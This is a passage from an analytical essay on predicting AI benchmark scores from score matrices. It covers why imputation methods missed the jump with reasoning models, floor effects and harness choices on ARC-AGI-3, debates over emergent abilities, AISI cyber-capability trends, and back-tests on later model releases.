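$$x_{mb} = d_b + a_m + g_m w_b$$

Here $a_m$ is general capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's offset, $g_m$ is the model's skill at extended reasoning, and $w_b$ is how much the benchmark rewards that skill. If $g_m$ has the same value $c$ for every past model, the last term is $c\,w_b$ for all of them, and the old scores determine only the sum $d_b + c\,w_b$. Any value of $w_b$ therefore fits those scores equally well once $d_b$ adjusts, and a penalty on large values makes the fitted $w_b$ zero. For a new model with a different value $g'$, the prediction is off by $(g' - c)\,w_b$, where $w_b$ is the true value. In the example, $w_b$ is 0 for knowledge and 1 for mathematics, the older models have $g = -1$, and the reasoning model has $g = 2$, so the error on mathematics is 3 logits.

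The same thing happens if the skill did vary, but always linearly with general capability. If $g_m = r a_m + c$, the last term becomes $r w_b a_m + c\,w_b$, and the method cannot distinguish this from a benchmark with a slightly higher weight on general capability. The second factor can be detected only if the data include a model that departs from this relationship.

Real matrices are less extreme than the example. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point to an earlier analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, published months before o1, in which the second component of benchmark scores emphasized mathematics and coding. The older models therefore differed somewhat in these skills. But a factor that varies only a little is hard to learn well. Suppose the four older models differ from their average by only 0.2 on the reasoning factor, two above and two below. Their squared deviations sum to 0.16, and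 with a penalty of 0.1 the method recovers 0.16/0.26, or 62%, of the benchmark's true loading. For a new model 3 units away from the average, the missing 38% produces an error of about 1.2 logits, even if every model's position on the factor is known exactly.

### What a few reasoning models in the matrix change

Measuring more of the new model's scores is of limited help while it is the only model of its kind. Suppose we add a second mathematics benchmark, on which the older models scored the same as on the first, and the reasoning model gets 3 logits on it. The two seed scores now conflict, because the knowledge score predicts 0 on the first mathematics benchmark and the new mathematics score predicts 3. Both were perfect predictors among the older models, so the matrix gives no basis for choosing between them.

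The offset method averages them and predicts 1.5 logits, or 82%, which is about 13 points too low. For another knowledge benchmark, where the true score is 73%, the same averaging gives 2.5 logits, or 92%. The factors in BenchPress wouldn't correct either error if the column averages and spreads came from the older models. BenchPress fits a benchmark's loadings to whatever the offsets leave unexplained among models with scores on it. The offsets leave nothing unexplained for the older models, so the penalty sets the target benchmark's loadings to zero, and the correction is zero whatever the new model's factors are. A person who knows that both tests are mathematics tests would trust the mathematics score, but the matrix has no subject labels.

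Suppose the data also include two earlier reasoning models. One scores −1 on knowledge and 1 on both mathematics benchmarks, and the other scores 2 on knowledge and 4 on both mathematics benchmarks. Predictions from knowledge alone are still poor. The best line through all six models is "mathematics = knowledge", which predicts 1 logit, or 73%, for the new reasoning model. That is 22 points too low, and the same prediction would be 23 points too high for an ordinary model with the same knowledge score.

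With the mathematics seed, however, the prediction becomes exact. Each of the six models scores the same on both mathematics benchmarks, while knowledge and mathematics scores differ by −1 for some models and +2 for others. A regression therefore puts all its weight on the mathematics seed and predicts 3 logits, or 95%.

So the repair needs a seed score that shows which kind the new model is, and earlier models of that kind with scores on the target benchmark. The first reasoning model had no such predecessors, so no number of seed scores would have been enough. Even the second or third model of a kind may not benefit much, because most of the matrix is empty and its predecessors may have no score on the target benchmark.

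By May 2026, most of the models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could label were reasoning models (51 of 82), and BenchPress predicted their scores more accurately than those of the other 31. This fits the argument above but doesn't prove it, because the reasoning models are also more recent and usually score higher, and higher-scoring models were easier to predict in general.

In a better test of the argument, the two researchers took each model, removed every other model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with its own, and predicted its hidden scores again. Errors rose by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004 for the error in points). Removing all models from the same developer had no clear effect, so predictions benefit from models with a similar pattern of strengths, whoever built them. Even this test is easier than predicting scores for the first reasoning model, because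 many less similar reasoning models stayed in the table.

They also removed all other benchmarks in the target benchmark's category, such as the other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics score, and the error didn't detectably change. In the current matrix, then, a coding or science score may be about as useful for identifying a strong reasoner as another mathematics score. But this depends on correlations between subjects among the models already in the matrix, and a new kind of model may break those correlations.

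### The change in trend after o1

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-preview and o1-mini came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A 20-point gain, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes about 17 months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

The best model before the change was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. o1-preview is at 135.8, o1-mini at 136.6, and the full o1, released that December, at 142.7. At the slower rate, o1-preview's lead amounts to about one year of progress and o1's to about two. These values are uncertain (the 90% interval for o1-preview is 132.2 to 139.3), but o1's interval starts at 140.9, well above anything released before September.

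The 14 and the 6 are not a clean before-and-after comparison, however. The non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it overlaps with the reasoning series by more than five months. Non-reasoning progress also sped up within that period. The frontier rose only 1.4 points between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then 10 points in the next ten and a half months, or about 11 points a year, which is much faster than the series average.

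Ho and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the date of the change from the data. Their procedure put the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with growth nearly doubling from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. The date is uncertain, because the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Still, the release of reasoning models probably explains only part of the difference between 6 and 14.

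Pairs of related models give a more direct idea of what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 less than a month apart. Both have 671 billion parameters, and Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. Alibaba released "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, which score 139.0 and 144.8. The gaps of 6.6 and 5.7 points are close to o1-preview's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

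### Why the index held up better than predictions for single benchmarks

The index itself held up fairly well when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in frontier capability from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as close to a worst case, and compared it with the models that followed. The projection only slightly underestimated frontier capability over the next year, although every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

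This is weaker evidence for imputation than it sounds, because the index only has to get a kind of average right. With a slope of 1 for both benchmarks and a difficulty of 0 for knowledge and 1 for mathematics, the ECI equation fits the older models in the example exactly, and an older model with 73% on knowledge has a capability of 1. The reasoning model scores 73% on knowledge and 95% on mathematics, and no single capability can produce both scores. Without the penalty, the capability that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores is about 2.8.

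The index thus rises from 1 to 2.8, which seems a fair summary of a large improvement. But the curves now predict 94% on knowledge, which is 21 points too high, and 86% on mathematics, which is 9 points too low. The fit balances these opposite errors, so a score read off either curve is wrong. The capability estimate also depends on which benchmarks have results. With four knowledge benchmarks like the first and one mathematics benchmark, the same model's capability would be about 1.7.

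o1-mini and GPT-4.5 show the limitation in real data. One is a reasoning model and the other is not, but they are only a point apart on the index, at 136.6 and 137.6. Their curves therefore predict almost the same score for both on every benchmark. Wherever reasoning training matters a lot, at least one of those predictions has to be wrong.

Averaging over many benchmarks does have value. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons from the research organization METR, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon on models held out from the fit. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. For forecasts of a single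 benchmark, Ho and colleagues recommend first checking whether differences between kinds of capability are a major issue there. If so, they suggest it may be better to extrapolate that benchmark's own scores.

A direct test of the transition to reasoning models would fit an imputation method only to scores published before 12 September 2024, give it a few of o1-preview's scores as seeds, and predict the others. Ho and colleagues' forecast has the right cutoff but predicts only the index. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict benchmark scores for new releases from earlier models, but their 27 targets start after DeepSeek-R1, so their method could already learn from both R1 and o1. They avoided earlier targets because too few older models would be left to learn from. Their matrix has only 19 models from before December 2024, when o1 was fully released. The direct test would need a matrix with many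 more models from 2023 and 2024.

### Adding dimensions

The obvious remedy is to describe each model with more than one number. Ho and colleagues discuss Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found two main components. The first roughly matches their capability score. The second reflects the Claude models' strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics, rather than reasoning, and Burnham called it "Claudiness".

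BenchPress's second factor doesn't isolate reasoning either. GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, sits at the same end of it as Ministral 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, which are not reasoning models. This may be partly because most strong recent models reason, so reasoning skill now rises with general capability and the first factor captures it. That would work well until a strong model doesn't fit the pattern. BenchPress predicted hidden scores less accurately with more than two factors, so simply adding factors isn't a solution. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the two-factor structure as a property of their current data and say that a third factor may emerge as the matrix grows.

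A Bayesian version of the ECI from 2026 goes further and gives each model four abilities. Its expected score for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is a positive number for how much the benchmark draws on that ability, $d_b$ is its difficulty and $c_b$ is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Being Bayesian, the fit produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best value. The developers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

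| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | the WMDP chemistry and biology tests, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval (long tasks) |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older question-answering tests |

The four axes were partly a response to human results. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Four axes can represent both patterns, which a single ranking cannot, and they also predict left-out benchmark scores clearly better than one axis does.

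The gain required strong assumptions, because only 6% of the table has scores and the average test-taker has about six. Without them, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The developers assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people on every axis, and added the softer assumption that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The runs agreed on the axes only when the fit included both assumptions. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even with both.

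None of this would have predicted o1. The test on left-out scores removes one score at a time, leaving other models of the same kind in the table, so it measures interpolation. The four axes also don't separate the two skills in the worked example, science recall and difficult mathematics. Both fall mainly on the second axis, so a model that improved only at mathematics would get predictions that are too high for science recall and too low for mathematics. The family assumption is that a new release improves by an amount that depends on the time since the last one, which is a poor guide when the training method changes. The newest models' positions on the Legacy QA axis come almost entirely from this assumption, because no frontier model has been run on the tests that define that axis most purely.

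The developers suggest fitting the model to an older snapshot and checking its forecasts against later releases, but they list this as future work. A snapshot from August 2024 would be the most informative.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models add another complication, which also affects familiar kinds of model. Many of them have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls roughly how much the model writes before it answers. One model name then covers several sets of scores, but a score matrix usually has only one row for it.

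Suppose a model scores 1 logit on knowledge at any effort, but on mathematics it scores 1 at low effort and 3 at high effort. If its row contains the high-effort results, imputation may correctly predict that it will get 95% on another mathematics benchmark at high effort, but a user who runs it at low effort to save money will get 73%. Mixing settings within a row causes more trouble. If the developer ran one mathematics test at high effort and another at low effort, the 2-logit difference looks like a difference in skill between two kinds of mathematics, and the factors may encode it that way.

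BenchPress stores the reasoning effort, tools and other settings with each score where possible, and notes whether these match the setting chosen for that model. Its prediction method uses only the scores, though, so effort is a hidden variable. BenchPress keeps one setting per model because near-duplicate rows would make the test too easy. A method could predict a model's high-effort score almost directly from its medium-effort one.

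Ho and colleagues instead took the highest score when a model had results under several settings. This makes sense for measuring the frontier, but the resulting row may combine scores from different settings and so describe a model that nobody can run. Taking the highest score also favors lucky results. If the scores from five equally good settings differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest is on average 2.3 points above the true score. With two settings, the excess is 1.1 points. Models tested under more settings therefore get more inflated scores, which raises their estimated capability.

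Comparisons between models can also mix settings. In the same study's table, Claude Opus 4 has a capability of 2.26 with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 2.22 with a budget of 64,000. The table doesn't show how far apart the two would be with equal budgets, and a prediction for either model has the same ambiguity.

The four-axis version treats each effort level as a separate test-taker, so no row mixes settings. It links the levels to the same base release but doesn't assume that higher effort gives better scores, since a model can overthink an easy question. However, separating the levels spreads the known scores over more rows, and the table already has too few scores to determine four abilities without assumptions.

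## Benchmarks and tasks where scores stay near zero and then jump

Imputation can also fail because of the benchmark, even when the new model is ordinary. This is common with new benchmarks because designers usually want them to be too hard for current models, so the early scores are all near zero.

### Why floor scores leave the curve open

In the ECI equation, a model's expected score on a benchmark is $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$. Suppose the strongest model tested so far has a capability of 156 on the ECI scale and scores 0.5% on a new benchmark. A score of 0.5% is −5.3 logits, so $\alpha(156 - D) = -5.3$, which rearranges to

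$$D = 156 + \frac{5.3}{\alpha}$$

Any slope can fit the score if paired with the right difficulty. A slope of 0.1 fits with a difficulty of about 208.9, and a slope of 0.5 fits with a difficulty of 166.6.

| Capability | Shallow curve (α = 0.1, D = 208.9) | Steep curve (α = 0.5, D = 166.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.28% | 0.02% |
| 156 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 160 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 163 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 167 | 1.5% | 55% |

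The curves differ by a quarter of a point at 150 and by more than 50 points at 167. For a model $\delta$ points above 156, the predicted logit is $-5.3 + \alpha\delta$, so for a given $\delta$ the forecast depends only on the slope $\alpha$, which can't be estimated from a single floor score.

Results from a weaker model could in principle show whether the curve is shallow or steep, but the test would have to be very large. On 100 questions, a model at 150 would average 0.28 right answers under the shallow curve and 0.02 under the steep one, so it would probably score zero either way. On 1,000 questions, it would average nearly three right answers under the shallow curve, with only a 6% chance of none, so a zero would be some evidence against that curve. The hardest benchmarks tend to be much smaller than that.

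Ho and colleagues minimize squared gaps in the score itself, so a 5-point miss elsewhere in the table counts 400 times as much as a quarter-point gap. Because the smaller gap barely affects the fit, the slope also depends heavily on the penalty and the starting values. Ho and colleagues report much higher uncertainty for the difficulties of the newest benchmarks than for those of older ones.

Fitting scores in logits, as BenchPress does, gives more weight to small differences near zero, but it also amplifies chance variation. A score of zero has no finite logit, so it has to be replaced with a small positive value. Replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9 logits and replacing it with 0.01% gives −9.2, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

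The floor can also be above zero. On multiple-choice tests, models that can't answer the questions score near the guessing rate, which is 25% with four options per question. The logit transform doesn't treat that rate as a special value, so a method without a guessing term may count the difference between 24% and 27% as a small difference in skill.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly scores can rise from near zero. It is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that a model must play without instructions, working out the rules and the goal as it goes. According to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March release, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%.

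The next two models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5%. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

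| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring | 0.18% | −6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1 June | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by late July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% | 6.9 |

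On the Standard harness, the rise from June to September looks much steadier in logits than in percentages, at between 1.4 and 1.7 logits per step. A forecaster with the June, July and September results could have fitted a reasonable curve. But a curve through the scores available in May would have been flat or even falling, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the older Claude Opus 4.6, despite being at the top of the general-capability ranking by Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

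Those early differences were mostly noise. The leaderboard set has 55 games, and the first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of that game's score. Finishing one first level as efficiently as a person therefore adds about 0.12 points to the total. The 0.50% score equals about four such levels, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is less than one. The first levels are deliberately easy, and the designers accept that a random player will sometimes win one.

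The BenchPress offset formula can be applied to the same six spring scores, although BenchPress itself would have left the column out because it has too few scores. The scores average −5.95 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.58. For a new model three standard deviations above the field on its other benchmarks, which is a very large lead, the formula predicts −5.95 + 3 × 0.58 = −4.2 logits, or 1.5%. Predicting 62.7% would have required a lead of about 11 standard deviations. A standardized score cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 9.1 even in a column where all 84 models have results, so no set of seed scores could have given an offset that large.

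### How the scoring rule steepens the curve

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model completes levels, not on the share of games it solves. For each level a model completes, the scorer divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first.

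Suppose successive models each complete one more level than the last and also waste fewer actions:

| Levels completed | Actions compared with the human baseline | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as many | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 times as many | 5% |
| 3 | 1.5 times as many | 18% |
| 4 | 1.2 times as many | 46% |
| 5 | the same | 100% |

The underlying progress is steady, but the score stays near zero for the first model and then jumps. The scoring rule also puts ordinary people well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although people can finish every game.

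The fixed scoring formula is probably only partly responsible for the jump, because the score for a single game may tend to be either very low or very high. ARC Prize expected models to solve games wastefully before they solved them efficiently, but found that frontier models were more all-or-nothing. Once a model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With the harness on which it did best, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

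### Harnesses at the floor

A model can also score near zero because its harness keeps it from using an ability it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around a few public games and then try them on others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without one. A score matrix without the special-harness results would show the same zero for both games.

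OpenAI found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories (compaction), the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that favors its models, but ARC Prize has since run its own tests with these features, and they helped GPT-6 Astra even more. The Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

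On the Standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With no reasoning, it scores 35.2%, twice its low-effort score. On the Provider Adapter harness, all six settings score between 96.7% and 99.9%. At maximum effort, the change of harness adds 3.7 logits for Astra, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. An imputation method therefore couldn't correct for the harness by adding the same number of logits to every model's score.

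The early scores in the table above aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it changed its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. Some of the rise after May may come from the new prompt.

### The index over the same months

The general capability of frontier models rose much less abruptly. The ECI frontier would rise by about 7 points in the six months from March to September at Epoch AI's measured rate of 14 points a year. Over the same period, ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness rose by 5.8 logits. If capability rose by 7 points, the slope of the benchmark's curve was about 0.83 logits per point. If Astra was further ahead, say 11 points as in the example with the two curves, the slope was about 0.53. Either way,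 the steep curve in that example was much closer to the truth than the shallow one, but the spring scores gave no evidence for it.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics problem set, changed similarly over a longer period. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. The claimed score for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is now 98%, a gain of 6.8 logits over 14 months. The index would rise by about 16 points in that time at its usual rate, so the slope is roughly 0.4 logits per index point.

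The 5% and 98% scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 has 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, so some of the early failures may have been due to faulty problems. But the increase is too large for the corrections to plausibly explain most of it. In 2025, Ho and colleagues' fit had placed the hardest benchmarks well beyond the best models, an estimate they already suspected was too high.

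### Whether abilities appear abruptly

This problem arises whether AI systems gain abilities suddenly or gradually. Both curves in the first example are smooth, and the forecast still fails. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether the gains are sudden, and the answer affects how much warning a better test could give.

Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their further condition that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it directly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts examples from Wei and colleagues, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On each task, models scored no better than chance up to some size and then improved quickly.

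Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that some of these jumps come from the metric. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, the chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
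| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 90% |

Per-token accuracy improves gradually while the benchmark score goes from near zero to 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model of size $s$ has a hidden continuous score $Z_s$ and passes when $Z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The benchmark score is then $P(Z_s > \tau)$, which can change sharply even when the distribution of $Z_s$ shifts smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates that several of the jumps reported in 2022 disappear under smooth measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct tokens.

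A smooth measure helps imputation only if somebody publishes scores on it. A score matrix contains the benchmark's official metric, which is also what users want to predict. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every jump, the official scores in the matrix would still be zeros.

However, the choice of metric doesn't seem to explain every jump, because recent work also finds jumps in continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers also see sharp transitions in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during training.

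*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a sequence that the model had already seen once in the prompt. All ten runs learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, but only some runs of the smaller models did. The point at which runs learned the task varied randomly, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

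The measure here was the probability of the correct next token, which is continuous. It stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. They copied the patterns of 16 attention heads (the components that compute these patterns) from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it. This recovered most of the gain without further training, which is good evidence of a real change inside the model. However, most saved copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" means within less than about 1% of training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and each task was a single prompt.

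Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, even under continuous loss metrics, repeated training runs split into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't. The chance that a run learns the task changes smoothly with model size. Suppose 30% of runs at a given size learn a task and score 100%, while the rest score 0%. A prediction of 30%, the average, is off by 70 points for the runs that succeed and 30 for those that fail, an average error of 42 points. Data about other models of that size would not improve the prediction unless they showed which group the new model was in.

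Zhao and colleagues also found that the split can appear at sizes well below the one where most runs succeed. Someone who trained many copies of a model could therefore treat a few successes at smaller sizes as a warning. Frontier developers can't afford to train that many, so the warning is mostly of theoretical interest for them.

### Why averages look smooth

Benchmarks with many varied tasks usually give smooth curves, and this is compatible with every single task being all-or-nothing. Suppose each task has its own threshold $T$, and a model solves it if its capability $C$ is above $T$. The benchmark score is the share of thresholds below $C$. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) centered on $D$ with scale $1/\alpha$, that share is exactly

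$$P(T < C) = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

This is the ECI equation. A benchmark made entirely of sudden jumps can fit it perfectly, and the slope $\alpha$ then describes how widely the thresholds where the jumps occur are scattered. Their standard deviation is about $1.8/\alpha$, which is 18 points for a slope of 0.1 and 3.6 points for a slope of 0.5. At 14 points a year, those are about 15 months and 3 months of progress.

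Scores should therefore rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks all need the same missing skill than on a broad collection of unrelated tasks. ARC-AGI-3 may be one of the fast-rising benchmarks, since every game requires working out unknown rules by experiment. A person who knows the tasks can guess how fast scores will rise while every model is still near zero, but an imputation method that uses only scores can't.

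Epoch AI's first systematic tests of predictability found the same contrast between averages and single tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), based on work by Epoch AI researcher David Owen, used models in 36 sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range in computing power. It estimated each model's loss, meaning its error at predicting text, from its size and the amount of training data. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score, rather than predicting from other benchmark scores. The back-tests hid the results of the models with the lowest loss and predicted them from the rest.

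For aggregate scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew gradually with distance. Single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors, especially tasks scored by multiple choice. The predictions still clearly beat a baseline that guessed each task's average.

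An average is easier to predict partly because errors cancel when the fit places one task's rise too early and another's too late. The average also usually stays above zero, since scores on a few tasks have begun to rise while the others are still at zero. Epoch AI says that a forecast needs some existing progress, because steep rises are hard to foresee from poorly performing models alone.

These results are from 2023, before reasoning models, and the largest systems then were far below today's. They also relied on knowing a model's size and training data, which a score matrix doesn't include. The 6-point figure is best read as evidence about broad averages that have already risen from near zero. It doesn't transfer to a new, narrow benchmark or to one dangerous skill within a broad benchmark.

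### The cyber trend

Missing a jump in cyberattack skills would matter a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons like METR's on a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80%. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches that rate on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two models are a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

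The estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But as with the perfect line in the mathematics example, agreement among the earlier models was little evidence that the next ones would follow the same trend.

The size of the excess is hard to measure because the new models have nearly reached the top of the suite. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The longest task is 12 hours, and AISI has timed few people on the longest tasks.

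AISI also runs two larger simulations of attacks on small, undefended company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and whether it finishes. The step count shows progress before a model's first complete attack, which a pass-or-fail score would not.

No model had solved the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", until AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Both versions have the same name, so a score matrix with one row per model would show either 0% or 30% for "Cooling Tower", depending on when somebody filled in the cell.

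## Tests that predict models released later

The test that comes closest to a real test of imputation deletes every model released after the one being predicted, then predicts that model's scores from the remaining data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models released between January and November 2025. With five seed scores, BenchPress's median error was 4.8 points, barely above its 4.6-point error on random gaps. But the 4.8 figure is too low because it counts the seed scores as perfect predictions. Without them, the error is probably a little over 6 points.

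### The release test

The 27 target models run from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress to the models released before it, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the target's scores at random, and predicted the rest. They repeated this with ten random selections of revealed scores and took the median. They picked the date range before looking at any errors, so they can't have chosen it to make the method look better.

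The median target had an error of 9.2 points with one seed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. As a percentage of the true score, the errors were 15.6%, 8.4% and 5.0%. Individual models varied a lot:

| Target model | Its scores in the matrix | Older models | Error, 1 seed | Error, 5 seeds | Error, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 23 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
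| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 34 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| o3 | 44 | 37 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 44 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 30 | 49 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 52 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 56 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 59 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

A single seed score is not much use. With one seed, BenchPress misses by about as much here as guessing each benchmark's average did in the random-gap test (10.0 points), though the two tests cover different cells. That one score sets the model's whole offset, so any noise or special strength in it shifts every other prediction.

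With one seed, GPT-5's error was 14.0 points, the second highest of the 27 models, even though the older models included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, whose release dates in the matrix are one month earlier. With five seeds, the error fell to 4.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved much more slowly, and its error was still 5.7 points with ten seeds.

Adding older models helped less than adding seeds. The number of older models grew from 23 for DeepSeek-R1 to 59 for GPT-5.1, but with one seed, the median error was 9.2 points for both the first 13 targets by date and the last 14. With five seeds, it was 5.6 points for the earlier group and 4.7 for the later one.

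### Seed scores counted as perfect predictions

Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that they count each revealed score as an error of zero. For a model with 40 scores, 10 of them revealed, the median therefore covers 30 prediction errors and 10 zeros.

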